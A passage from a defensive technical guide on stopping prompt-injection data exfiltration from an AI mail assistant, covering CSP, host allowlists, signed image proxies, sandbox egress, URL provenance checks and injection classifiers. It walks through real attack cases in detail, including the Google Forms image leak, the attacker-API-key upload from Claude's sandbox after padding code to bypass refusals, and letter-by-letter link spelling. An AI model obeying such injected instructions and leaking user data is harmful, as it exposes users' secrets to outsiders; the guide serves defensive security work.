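Links are harder to give up because users need them, for example to open a delivery's tracking page or check an answer's sources. Showing the full destination keeps links usable and helps when the address is obviously strange, but it helps less when the address contains a stolen login code. In a long address, the code 482913 looks like an order number, and an attacker can encode it so that even a careful reader would not recognise it. Approval dialogs have the same limitation, since the user must judge an address without knowing what its parts mean.

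For links to the user's own messages, the model can write a short identifier, such as "message 3", instead of an address. The application then checks that the message exists and builds the link from its own records. Shopify uses a similar design, which it calls cards, to show answers faster. The model writes a special link, and the application replaces it with content from elsewhere. In the mail assistant, this design would leave the model no place to put the code, but it does not work for outside pages that the application has no record of.

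### The same answer on another display

Text sanitised for a web page may not be safe to display elsewhere. The cloudstreet-dev chapter lists PDF exports, email summaries, Slack messages and mobile notifications as separate displays, each with its own rules for loading external content. Some PDF generators fetch outside images during the export, so data can leave before anyone opens the file. An email program may load images that the web page would have blocked. A mobile app and a web page may use different Markdown parsers, so an answer that is safe in one may contain a working link in the other.

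*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that an application may save a model's output as a report, support ticket or comment and later show it to another user without cleaning it. The paper is concerned with scripts, but an image address can be stored and displayed in the same way. The application should therefore clean the text for each display just before showing it, even if it has already cleaned the text for the chat page.

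Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, need their own kind of cleaning because they respond to ANSI escape codes, character sequences that change colours or move the cursor. An HTML sanitiser would not remove these codes, because they have no special meaning in HTML. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant for the terminal, did not filter them from tool descriptions and outputs, so an attacker could use them to hide instructions from the user. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry now covers terminals.

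Clickable links are much riskier in a chat app than on a web page, because link previews remove the need for a click. A developer who accepts the risk on the web page may not realise this. PromptArmor tested link previews with OpenClaw, an AI agent that takes instructions through messaging apps, and found it vulnerable by default on Telegram. The test server received the private data as soon as the agent's message arrived.

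Users can prevent this by setting `linkPreview` to `false` in the Telegram section of OpenClaw's configuration file. With that change, PromptArmor's test server no longer receives the data. Slack's two settings, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, apply to one message at a time, so any code that posts a message without them can leak data again. Neither change removes the link, so a user who clicks it still sends the data.

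PromptArmor expects many other agents to have the same problem. On its public test site, people can test combinations of agent and messaging app and report the results. These voluntary reports can identify unsafe combinations, but they can't show how common those are. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats or channels, so that an organisation could turn previews off only where an agent writes. Until they do, removing outside links before posting is safer for the mail assistant than relying on a preview setting, because it also prevents users from clicking the links.

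Leaks through tools bypass all these displays. If the injected email makes the mail assistant fetch a web page with 482913 in the address, the request goes out before the model has written an answer for the sanitiser to clean.

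## Restricting which servers the application can contact

A developer can also restrict the connections that a model's output can cause. A content security policy (CSP) does this in the browser, and a firewall or proxy does it for servers and sandboxes. These controls allow connections only to listed hosts, so they don't depend on detecting an injection or unusual Markdown. Their main weakness is that a permitted host may pass the data to an outsider.

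### What a Content Security Policy blocks

The server normally sends the policy in an HTTP header, which precedes the page's content. A developer can also put the policy in a `meta` element inside the page, but it then doesn't apply to anything above that element. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, the browser checks each request against the policy before sending it, and again at each redirect. This rules out the failure in SearchLeak, where Copilot's sanitiser ran too late.

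A policy consists of directives, each of which lists the permitted sources for one kind of request. Four of them matter most for exfiltration:

| Directive | What it restricts | Uses `default-src` if absent? |
|---|---|---|
| `img-src` | Images | Yes |
| `connect-src` | Requests and WebSocket connections that scripts open, and the extra "ping" that a link can send when the user clicks it | Yes |
| `frame-src` | Other pages embedded in the page | Yes |
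| `form-action` | Addresses to which a form can send its contents | No |

The mail assistant's page could use this policy, which a server would send as a single line:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'self';
  style-src 'self';
  img-src 'self' https://photos.example.com;
  connect-src 'self';
  form-action 'self'
```

`'self'` means the site that the page came from. The page can load its own scripts and styles, and its scripts can contact only its own server. Pictures can come from that server or from a host where the company keeps photographs of the user's contacts. The policy has no separate rule for frames, fonts or video, so `default-src 'none'` blocks them. Forms need their own line because `form-action` doesn't fall back to `default-src`. If the model writes an image address that points to the outsider's server and contains 482913, the browser blocks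 the request, whichever notation the model used.

According to W3C, a policy without `default-src` can't prevent exfiltration because some requests have no directive of their own. One example is prefetching, in which the browser loads something the user may need next. A single loose directive can also let data out, even if the others are strict. With `img-src *`, the page could load images from any web server, and data could leave in the image URLs.

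Some products have no policy. Dify is an open-source platform for building chatbots and other language-model applications. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, the security researcher veganmosfet built a chatbot from a Dify template and gave it two PDF documents, one with hidden instructions. When the user asked about prompt engineering, Dify retrieved the hidden text, and the model wrote an image address with the user's name as a parameter. Dify's chat page applied no CSP to images by default, so the browser sent the name to an outside server.

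Dify builds its CSP from an optional list of permitted domains, and veganmosfet (2026), in *XSS in Dify could lead to Workspace Takeover*, found that it applies no policy if the list is blank. On self-hosted installations with a blank list, the chat page ran JavaScript hidden in chart definitions. If a workspace's owner opened the log of such a conversation, the script could invite the attacker as an administrator. Dify fixed that flaw in version 1.13.0, and veganmosfet advises operators to set a CSP as well as upgrade. They should also check that the resulting header restricts images, since a policy written to stop scripts may not.

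Desktop apps also need a rule restricting which servers they can contact. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898* describes how the macOS app for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, automatically loaded remote images from the model's answers. An attacker who injected an instruction could use this to send API keys or source code to their own server.

### Clicked links and other gaps

A CSP does not restrict where an ordinary link leads. The standard's `form-action` check applies only to form submissions and allows every other kind of navigation. If the user clicks a link to the outsider's server with 482913 in the address, the browser opens it. An earlier draft had a directive to restrict navigation, `navigate-to`, but the working group removed it in 2022. According to a comment in WebKit Bugzilla (2022), the bug tracker for Safari's browser engine, the directive had almost no support from browser makers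 other than Chrome, which had it behind an experimental flag and whose developers also wanted it removed. The sanitiser therefore has to handle links without the CSP.

*Connection Allowlists*, by Google's West, who also edits the CSP standard, describes further gaps. A CSP does not fully cover WebRTC, which browsers use for direct connections such as video calls, or DNS prefetching, in which the browser looks up a host name in advance. West proposes a separate header with a single list covering every connection a page opens. He argues that dividing requests by type makes a policy harder to write without making it safer, since a leak through a font request is as bad as one through an image request.

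Chrome has supported this header since version 152 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Helme's *Connection Allowlist*, written during Chrome's trial of the feature, lists navigations among the connections the header checks. That should cover clicked links, though a developer should test this before relying on it. In the mail assistant, the header would then also stop the user from opening a parcel's tracking page unless the developer had listed the delivery company. The header therefore suits applications whose answers need few outside links.

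West's draft is not on W3C's standards track, so a developer still needs a CSP for other browsers. The new header also applies to one page at a time, so a script injected by an attacker could open a less restricted page on the same site and send the data from there.

### How permitted hosts leak data

Connection Allowlists would not stop data theft through relays like the Teams and Bing services in the Copilot attacks, because the browser is contacting a permitted host.

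A permitted host can leak data without forwarding anything if outsiders can store data on it. The image leak in the mail program Superhuman happened despite a CSP, because the policy permitted images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how injected text led the assistant to write the contents of emails into the address of the attacker's form and present that address as an image. Google Forms accepts answers in a web address, so the browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the same trick against Codex. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw, which PromptArmor reported in April 2026.

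Google's code editor Antigravity limits its browsing agent to a default list of domains, but Willison noticed that the list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a web page containing injected instructions led the agent to collect credentials and code and send them to webhook.site.

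An allowed domain can also change owners. Salesforce's content security policy for Agentforce, its AI agent product, still permitted every host under a domain whose registration had expired. According to Willison, researchers at Noma Security registered the domain in 2025 and received data about sales leads in their server's log. Salesforce corrected the policy and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

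A CSP can limit a host to one path, such as a folder of logos, but the browser ignores that limit after a redirect. It still blocks an image request that is redirected to an unlisted host. W3C chose to drop the path check after redirects because enforcing it would let a hostile page work out where other sites redirect their visitors. If Superhuman had permitted only a path on docs.google.com that excluded forms, an attacker could still have reached a form if another permitted host redirected to any address it received.

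Redirects are more dangerous for links, because the CSP doesn't check navigation from a clicked link at any stage. Suppose the sanitiser keeps only links to permitted hosts, but one of those hosts forwards visitors to any address given in a URL parameter. A link to that host passes the sanitiser, and when the user clicks it, the host sends the browser to the outsider's server, along with the code.

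### Auditing each entry

Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that attackers absolutely can't use for exfiltration. A developer can catch the failures described above by going through the list entry by entry:

1. Find out whether the application needs the host. Browsers have a report-only mode, in which they report violations of a policy without blocking anything. If the developer tests a policy without the host and no legitimate request appears in the reports, the entry can go.
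2. Check who owns the domain and when its registration expires. Replace a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, which permits every host under the domain, with the exact host names in use.
3. Look for services that fetch addresses supplied by users, such as link previews, image search and file converters. Give each one an address on a test server and watch the server's log. A request from the permitted host's own machines means that it is a relay.
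4. Look for redirects, especially in login pages and tracking links, which often take the next address as a parameter. Try an outside address there.
5. Find out who can write to the host or read its logs. Open an ordinary account from outside the organisation, then try to save a form answer, file or comment with one request. Check whether the account can see visitors' requests or statistics about them.
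6. Remove any host that fails. If the application needs its images, copy them to a host that does nothing except deliver files from the developer.

The audit covers a host only as it was on the day it was done, so the developer has to repeat it. Repeating it is practical if the list of hosts is short and each host has a single purpose.

The violation reports need protection too. Under the standard, browsers remove any username, password and fragment (the part after a `#`) from a blocked address before reporting it, but keep the path and parameters. If the CSP blocks an image that would have leaked the code 482913, the report is good evidence that an injection worked, but it also exposes the code to anyone with access to the reports. The attacker also controls part of the report's text, so W3C advises developers to escape that text before showing it on a dashboard.

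### Image proxies and signed addresses

Some applications need to show pictures, such as newsletter illustrations, from servers that the developer can't list in advance. A common solution is an image proxy, a server belonging to the application that fetches each picture and passes it to the browser. The CSP then needs to permit only the proxy.

A proxy that fetches any address only moves the leak from the browser to the server, because the proxy acts as another relay. When PromptArmor reported an image leak in the note-taking service Notion in December 2025, its advice included preventing attackers from using Notion's image servers as an open redirect around the CSP.

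Signed addresses close this gap. The application holds a secret key that the model never sees. For each picture it chooses to show, it computes

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, full image address)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a key and a text into a 256-bit number, which nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The application uses this number as a signature for the image address and sends the browser a proxy address that includes the image address and the signature. The proxy recomputes the signature and refuses the request if the two differ. If the model adds the login code to a signed address, the signature no longer matches, and the model can't produce a new one without the key.

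Signing works only if the application signs images it selected itself. Code that signs every image in the model's answer just before displaying it would also sign the outsider's address. The mail assistant, for example, could safely sign the contact photographs from the user's address book.

Images from the original emails need one more precaution. An outsider could put sixty images in a message, one for each possible digit in each of the code's six positions, and inject instructions for the model to show the six that match the code. Every address would be unaltered and correctly signed, but the outsider could read the code from the six requests. To prevent this, the application can fetch and store all of a message's images when the message arrives, so the requests don't depend on what the model writes.

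Signing addresses also works only if the key stays secret. Dify signs file addresses with HMAC-SHA256, and its sample configuration includes a default key. The documentation tells operators to replace this key before production, since anyone could otherwise look it up and use it to sign addresses.

### Servers and code sandboxes

A CSP has no effect on requests from the application's servers or from a sandbox, so those requests need egress control. The network should refuse every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. Typically, the sandbox can connect only to a proxy, which forwards requests only to listed hosts. This filtering must happen outside the sandbox because injected instructions may control the code inside it. The proxy must also check each redirect as a new request. If the mail assistant uses its sandbox only for calculations and charts, the list can be empty.

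Name lookups can carry data even when the firewall blocks every web connection. Before a program connects to a host, it sends a query to a DNS server to get the host's numerical address. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for the domain. Code in the sandbox could look up a name that begins with 482913 and ends with the outsider's domain. The outsider's DNS server would then receive the full name without the sandbox ever connecting to it. West's draft addresses the same problem in browsers by having the browser check a host name against the list before looking it up. For a sandbox, the simplest solution is to block its lookups and have the proxy look up names after checking them.

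An attacker may also have an account on a permitted host. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code sandbox network access, with a default setting called "Package managers only" that limited connections to a short list of hosts, mostly for installing software. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (October 2025) points out that the first host on the list was Anthropic's own API, through which programs use Claude and store files.

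In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document containing hidden instructions. Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and ran code that uploaded the file to Anthropic. The code contained the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account. An attacker could make several uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. Claude often refused when it saw the key in the document, but this defence was probabilistic. Rehberger got past it by surrounding the malicious code with harmless lines, and the network rule behind it then permitted the upload.

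Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed a process error. SecurityWeek notes that this reversal came after Rehberger had published the attack. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data out, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Watching is weak protection because an upload can finish before the user understands what the code does. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that attackers could use the same permitted host to take files from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

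Rehberger recommends that the sandbox communicate only with the account of the logged-in user. A list of allowed hosts can't enforce this, because a legitimate upload and a theft go to the same server and differ only in the API key. The proxy can enforce it by removing any key that the sandbox supplies and inserting the user's own. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, so the sandbox must accept the proxy's security certificate. If the sandbox doesn't need the API, removing its host from the list is simpler.

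Rehberger suspects that other hosts on the default list allow similar attacks. The list included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and upload files. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping copies of approved software packages on an internal server and letting the application contact only that server.

A list of allowed hosts is less useful for a tool that fetches web pages, since a user may ask about a page on any site. If the mail assistant has such a tool, the developer needs a rule that allows or blocks each exact web address instead of each host.

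## Checking each web address before it is fetched

Before the mail assistant opens a web page, a URL provenance check uses the origin of the address to assess whether it could contain the user's data. If the model has just composed the address, it may have included the code 482913, whereas an address that was already public when the conversation began is much less likely to contain it.

The application has to check each address before fetching it, because the displayed answer often shows no sign of theft. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that previewed links automatically. Hidden instructions made the agent send an unintended request about 89% of the time while the user saw a harmless reply. Safety evaluations based only on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks.

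### From trusted sites to public addresses

Older checks test whether a site is trustworthy. For example, Google's assistant Gemini screens links with Safe Browsing, the company's service for spotting dangerous sites, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*. This helps against sites already known for phishing or malware, but less against an outsider who registers a new domain to collect one login code.

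OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` to ChatGPT in December 2023 without explaining how the check judged addresses. The security company Tenable (2025) found that it always allowed addresses on bing.com. Some Bing links forward visitors to other sites, so Tenable's researchers could make ChatGPT contact any site they wanted.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and a strict list causes so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's current rule, Safe URL, lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if that exact address is already public.

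### How Safe URL decides

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that discovers public pages as a search engine does, and keeps an index of the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image, the application looks for the exact address in the index. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads the page or image. Otherwise the application either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

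As Rehberger understands the system in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an address that the user typed also passes and stays approved for the rest of the chat. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the check also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research.

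OpenAI doesn't explain when it refuses and when it asks. The mail assistant could divide the cases like this:

| Address | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | A recipe page the user wants summarised | Fetch |
| It is in the index | A news article linked from a newsletter | Fetch |
| It is unknown, and the user did not ask for it | An image address containing 482913 | Refuse |
| It is unknown, but the user asked for the page | A parcel's tracking page | Ask |

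The last row shows a drawback of the rule. A public crawler will rarely have seen a tracking page, a shared document or a booking confirmation, because each has an address made for one person. Safe URL therefore works better for questions about news and reference pages than for questions about links in personal mail.

The match has to cover the whole address. If the check ignored parameters, the model could put the code in one. If it ignored capitalisation in the path, the model could encode one bit in each letter by choosing whether to capitalise it, and twenty letters would be enough for a login code. A developer who wants a more forgiving match should fetch the index's copy of the address and discard the model's version.

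Exact matching also makes redirects less dangerous, because a redirect address with the code in its parameter would not normally be in the index. The application should still check each redirect, since the owner of an indexed page can change where that page redirects.

The index must also stay independent of what users do. If the crawler collected addresses from ChatGPT's own traffic, an address containing one user's data could enter the index and later pass the check. For the same reason, the index should not include an address just because a user approved it.

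### What OpenAI guarantees

OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. A fetched page may still mislead the user or contain injected instructions, and the user may approve an unsafe address. The promise also doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which of several public addresses the agent chooses, because it concerns only what an address contains. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges that gap, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger described this kind of leak in 2023 but still considers the new check a significant improvement.

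OpenAI's post doesn't report how many thefts Safe URL stops or how many harmless pages it refuses. The nearest outside measurement is in *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tested whether injected instructions could make agents reveal a confidential value. ChatGPT leaked the value in none of 48 valid trials, whereas the model accessed through OpenAI's API leaked it in up to 100%. The researchers could not see which of ChatGPT's defences had worked, so the result can't be credited to Safe URL. With only 48 trials, the result is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

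A provenance check protects only the requests that pass through it. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini's browsing tool sent a user's saved information and location to an outsider without asking for confirmation. Google had protected images and links in Gemini's answers, but not the browsing tool's requests. It has since changed the tool to prevent the attack. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it left the older check out of some of its apps.

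### Claude's rule and the links that got past it

Anthropic bases its check on the conversation instead of an index. Claude's web fetch tool, which retrieves the text of a page, accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, states that "Claude is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs." If an injected email persuades Claude to add 482913 to the outsider's address and open the result, the tool rejects the request because the combined address did not appear in the conversation before Claude wrote it.

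The software developer Ayush Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, found a way around the rule in the ordinary Claude app. Paul set up a server and asked Claude to open an address on it that included Paul's name, which the tool refused to do. Further tests showed that the tool accepted an address from any of three sources:

- the user's message
- the results of a web search
- a link on a page that Claude had already fetched

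The owner of a page decides which links appear on it. Paul's home page linked to one address for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on, and the server created further pages as Claude reached them. Claude could spell out a name by following links, and its tenth request ended in "ayush-paul". The tool accepted every request because the address had been on the previous page.

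Claude ignored or distrusted several crude attempts to make it do this with private data. Paul then disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a bot check, which told AI assistants to identify their user before entering. He made the defence part of the cover story by attributing the letter-by-letter route to the limits of Claude's own fetch tool. His server showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who inspected the site would have seen nothing odd. Claude keeps a summary of earlier conversations and can search them, and it used that memory to send the server Paul's name, home town and employer.

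An attacker would need ten links per page, one for each digit, to steal the login code from the mail assistant. Six fetches would reveal the full code, and the last address would end in 482913.

Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This makes the tool somewhat less convenient, since Claude can no longer follow a link from one page to another unless a search returns the address or the user supplies it.

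Developers who build on Claude's programming interface have to make that change themselves. A newer version of the documentation, in Chinese, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default. A setting called `url_sources` can turn each source off. For the mail assistant, the tool's definition could be:

```json
{
  "type": "web_fetch_20260318",
  "name": "web_fetch",
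  "max_uses": 2,
  "url_sources": {
    "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
    "server_tool_results": {
      "type": "only",
      "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
    }
  }
}
```

With these settings, Claude can fetch only addresses that appear in the user's messages or in web search results, and it can make at most two fetches per turn. The developer must also include the search tool in the request, or the interface returns an error.

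The line that excludes `client_tool_results`, the output of the developer's own tools, closes another gap. Claude might invent an address and write it into a command, which might then print it back in an error message. By default, the invented address would then count as having appeared in the conversation.

"User messages" need similar care. When the tool was released, Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into the same message as the user's request. If the mail assistant did this with retrieved emails, the tool would treat every link in an outsider's email as one the user had typed. The application should instead deliver emails as tool results, which the settings above exclude.

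Anthropic has added a narrower check for secrets. The tool rejects an address that appears to contain a password or API key unless the same credential is in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message. This should catch some keys that Claude copies from a file, but developers can't rely on it to catch a six-digit login code. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, but an address within that limit can still hold dozens of login codes.

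### How much the choice of an address reveals

Safe URL and Claude's rule both restrict which addresses the model can use, but the model still chooses among the permitted ones. If an attacker controls N permitted addresses and has told the model what each one stands for, a single fetch reveals up to log₂ N bits. The channel's leak capacity is the total the attacker can receive this way.

Radware used the method against ChatGPT in an attack called ZombieAgent. After Radware's earlier ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI had restricted which addresses ChatGPT could open. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ZombieAgent supplied a complete address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them one after another to spell out the stolen text. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless the address was in a public index or the user had provided it. This makes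 the attack harder to prepare, but Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red that a large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit.

With 36 addresses, each fetch reveals log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits. A six-digit code contains 19.93 bits, so the outsider needs four fetches to learn the whole code, provided the server receives them in order.

Using more addresses reduces the number of fetches. The last column of this table gives that number for a random 128-bit key, a typical long secret.

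| Addresses available | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 6 | 39 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1 | 7 |

The application could forbid the model to fetch an address twice. The order of the requests may also be lost, for example when a browser loads several images at once. A page-fetching tool usually preserves the order, because the model reads one page before it asks for the next. With 36 addresses, the possibilities are:

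| What the outsider's server sees | Codes it can distinguish | Bits | Enough for a six-digit code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fetches in order, repeats allowed | 36⁴ = 1,679,616 | 20.68 | Yes |
| Four fetches in order, no repeats | 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Five fetches, order lost, no repeats | 376,992 | 18.52 | No |
| Six fetches, order lost, no repeats | 1,947,792 | 20.89 | Yes |

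The values without order are the numbers of ways to choose five or six addresses from 36. To use these combinations, the model would have to translate the code into one, which is awkward to explain in an injected email. With sixty addresses, as in the attack on signed images, an outsider also needs six fetches but can give much simpler instructions.

These figures are the most that the choice of addresses can reveal, assuming the model follows the scheme perfectly. In practice, a longer scheme gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In *Silent Egress*, splitting a secret over several requests reduced one measure of leakage by 73%. But splitting also lets an attacker evade a defence that inspects each request alone, since no single request contains much of the secret. The timing of the requests might reveal a little more, beyond the maximums in the table.

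The number of available addresses depends on the rule. Under Safe URL, the model can compose an address as long as the result is in the index. An attacker could publish a separate page for every six-digit code, and if the crawler recorded them all, one fetch would reveal the code. This works only for short secrets. A 128-bit key has too many possible values to publish a page for each, so an attacker would have to send the key in pieces.

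Under Claude's rule, N can't be larger than the number of addresses in the conversation, which the application can count. If Claude could fetch only the ten addresses returned by a search, each fetch would reveal at most 3.32 bits. The rule failed in Paul's attack because each fetched page added new addresses to the conversation. Checking against an index would have blocked any of those pages that the crawler had not already recorded.

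A developer could let the mail assistant fetch an address automatically only if the address is in an independent index and has also appeared in the conversation. This would rule out addresses that an attacker creates during a conversation and addresses that the model composes to match a huge set of published pages. The attacker could still list 36 indexed pages in an email, unless the application ignored addresses from emails. The assistant would also refuse a larger number of harmless pages than under either rule alone.

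### Fetch limits and saved copies

Each fetch can reveal a few bits, so the number of fetches matters. Suppose the outsider controls 36 addresses and the bank's login page accepts three guesses. After three fetches, about 21 codes remain possible, and the outsider has a 14% chance of guessing correctly. After two, about 770 remain and the chance is 0.4%. After one, the chance is about 0.01%. A limit of two fetches would therefore protect the login code fairly well in this case. The limit works only if the application also keeps the number of available addresses small, because with 1,000 addresses two fetches reveal the entire code.

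Anthropic recommends that developers worried about exfiltration set `max_uses`, which limits the number of fetches. The tool has no limit by default. According to the newer documentation, the limit applies to a single turn, and failed fetches count towards it. Counting failures is sensible because an agent under an outsider's influence may try one address after another until one passes. The application also has good reason to stop the task after several refusals in a row.

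A limit on fetches per turn protects a login code better than a long-lived secret. The code expires within minutes, before the user has asked many more questions, whereas an API key may stay valid for months while the hostile email remains in the mailbox. With 36 addresses to choose from and two fetches per turn, an attacker could obtain a 128-bit key in thirteen turns. To prevent this, the application would need a limit across conversations, which would soon hinder a user who does a lot of research.

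Rehberger proposes two ways to hide repeated requests from the outsider. The application could keep a copy of each response for a few minutes, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would interfere with the simplest attack, which uses one address for each of the ten digits, because only about 15% of six-digit codes have no repeated digit (482913 is one of them). But these measures add little against a prepared attacker. With 36 addresses, being unable to repeat one loses the attacker only a quarter of a bit of information over four fetches.

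Saved copies help much more if the application makes them before the conversation. Suppose the crawler stores each page along with its address, and the mail assistant reads only the stored version. The outsider's server then receives no request when the assistant opens a page, so the outsider can't learn which page it chose. The application must not update a page in response to a user's request, because the update would reveal the choice. It must also deliver images from its own copies. The user gets older information, which matters for train times or prices but not for most articles.

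Claude's fetch tool also caches pages and uses the cached copies by default, but Anthropic does this to save time and avoid redundant requests. Its documentation warns that this behaviour may change. Fetching a page that isn't in the cache still sends a request to the outside server, so developers should not treat the cache as a security control.

### Asking the user

When the check can't establish that an address is safe, the application can let the user decide. ChatGPT shows a warning titled "Check this link is safe", which explains that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with an outside site. It then shows the address and offers to copy or open it. OpenAI also describes showing users the information that would be sent and asking them to confirm. Users can judge this information more easily than a long address. Most people would decline if the dialog showed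 that the request would send a login code from their bank to an unknown site.

For the mail assistant, the dialog should show the host name separately from the rest of the address, so that a familiar company name in the path does not mislead the user. It should also show any part of the address that matches the user's mail or files, and name the message it came from. The application has to write this text itself, because an injected email could make the model describe the request as routine.

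Matching finds only plain copies of the data. If the model has encoded it, the dialog should display a warning that the application can't interpret part of the address, and make refusal the default. Each approval should cover a single request to one exact address. If it covered the whole site, the model could send different data there without another approval.

An approval dialog does little to stop an outsider who learns private data from which address is fetched. Each of the 36 addresses looks harmless and contains nothing from the mailbox, so the dialog has no private data to show the user. The fetch limit therefore has to cover approved requests too.

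People may also approve requests without reading them. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings train people to do this, but it publishes no figures on how often ChatGPT's users open an unverified link or how long they look at the warning first. The risk also grows with the number of dialogs. If a user approved one dialog in ten without reading it, an attack that caused five independent dialogs would succeed about 41% of the time.

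The application should therefore refuse background requests, such as images and previews, without asking the user. It can also avoid many dialogs about legitimate links. For example, when a user wants to track a parcel, the application can display the link unchanged from the delivery company's email for the user to open, so the assistant does not need to fetch the page. A dialog is then necessary only when the user wants the assistant itself to read a page that the check does not recognise.

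## Detecting injected instructions and secrets in text

The checks on servers and web addresses apply fixed rules to a request, while other layers classify text by its meaning. Some scan the user's mail for hidden instructions or are meant to weaken the influence of those instructions on the model. Others scan the model's output for secrets such as the login code 482913. These layers are probabilistic, so they miss some attacks and flag some harmless text.

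### Marking untrusted text

The simplest input control changes how the application presents an email to the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text from the rest of the prompt, among Microsoft's defences. The mail assistant could mark the start and end of each email, or put an unusual character between its words. Its standing instructions would tell the model to treat marked text only as material to read. The markers should be random and new for each request. Otherwise an outsider could write the closing marker into an email, and the rest of the message would appear to come from a trusted source. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

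Both methods make the prompt slightly longer. They don't flag text as hostile, so nobody has to review alarms, and their errors appear in the assistant's behaviour. If the marking has too little effect, the model still follows the instructions in the hostile email. If the standing instructions are too strict, the model may refuse when the user says "do what Anna asks in her last message". Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style outweighed its label, which is a reason to expect the first error often.

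### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier scores how likely a piece of text, such as an email or web page, is to contain an injection. The developer sets a threshold, and the application withholds any text that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three such products, Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, as versions of BERT further trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. BERT is an older and much smaller kind of language model, so these detectors need little enough computing power to run on every message.

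The classifier usually lacks the context to judge a well-written attack. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie and says such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about staff restructuring. The email made ChatGPT send out an employee's details in 50% of tests. The EchoLeak email used similar office language to get past Microsoft's classifier.

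Two other detectors check how a model behaves when it reads the text. Data Sentinel gives a model the email with an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the email has probably changed its task, so the detector flags the email.

MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the retrieved text, since the user's request was absent from the second run. This catches injections that use unfamiliar wording, but it adds a second model run to each task.

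### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to rank its sources of instructions. The developer's standing instructions usually rank first and the user's request second, while text that arrives through a tool, including retrieved email, has no authority to give instructions. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. This changes the model's weights, so the application needs no extra step when it runs.

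The range of attacks used in training matters greatly. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI used self-play to train an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and trains its other models against it. Such an attacker can keep producing new attacks as the defending model improves. The training also has to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate tasks, since a model that ignored every request in an email would be safe but a poor assistant.

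### How rare attacks produce false alarms

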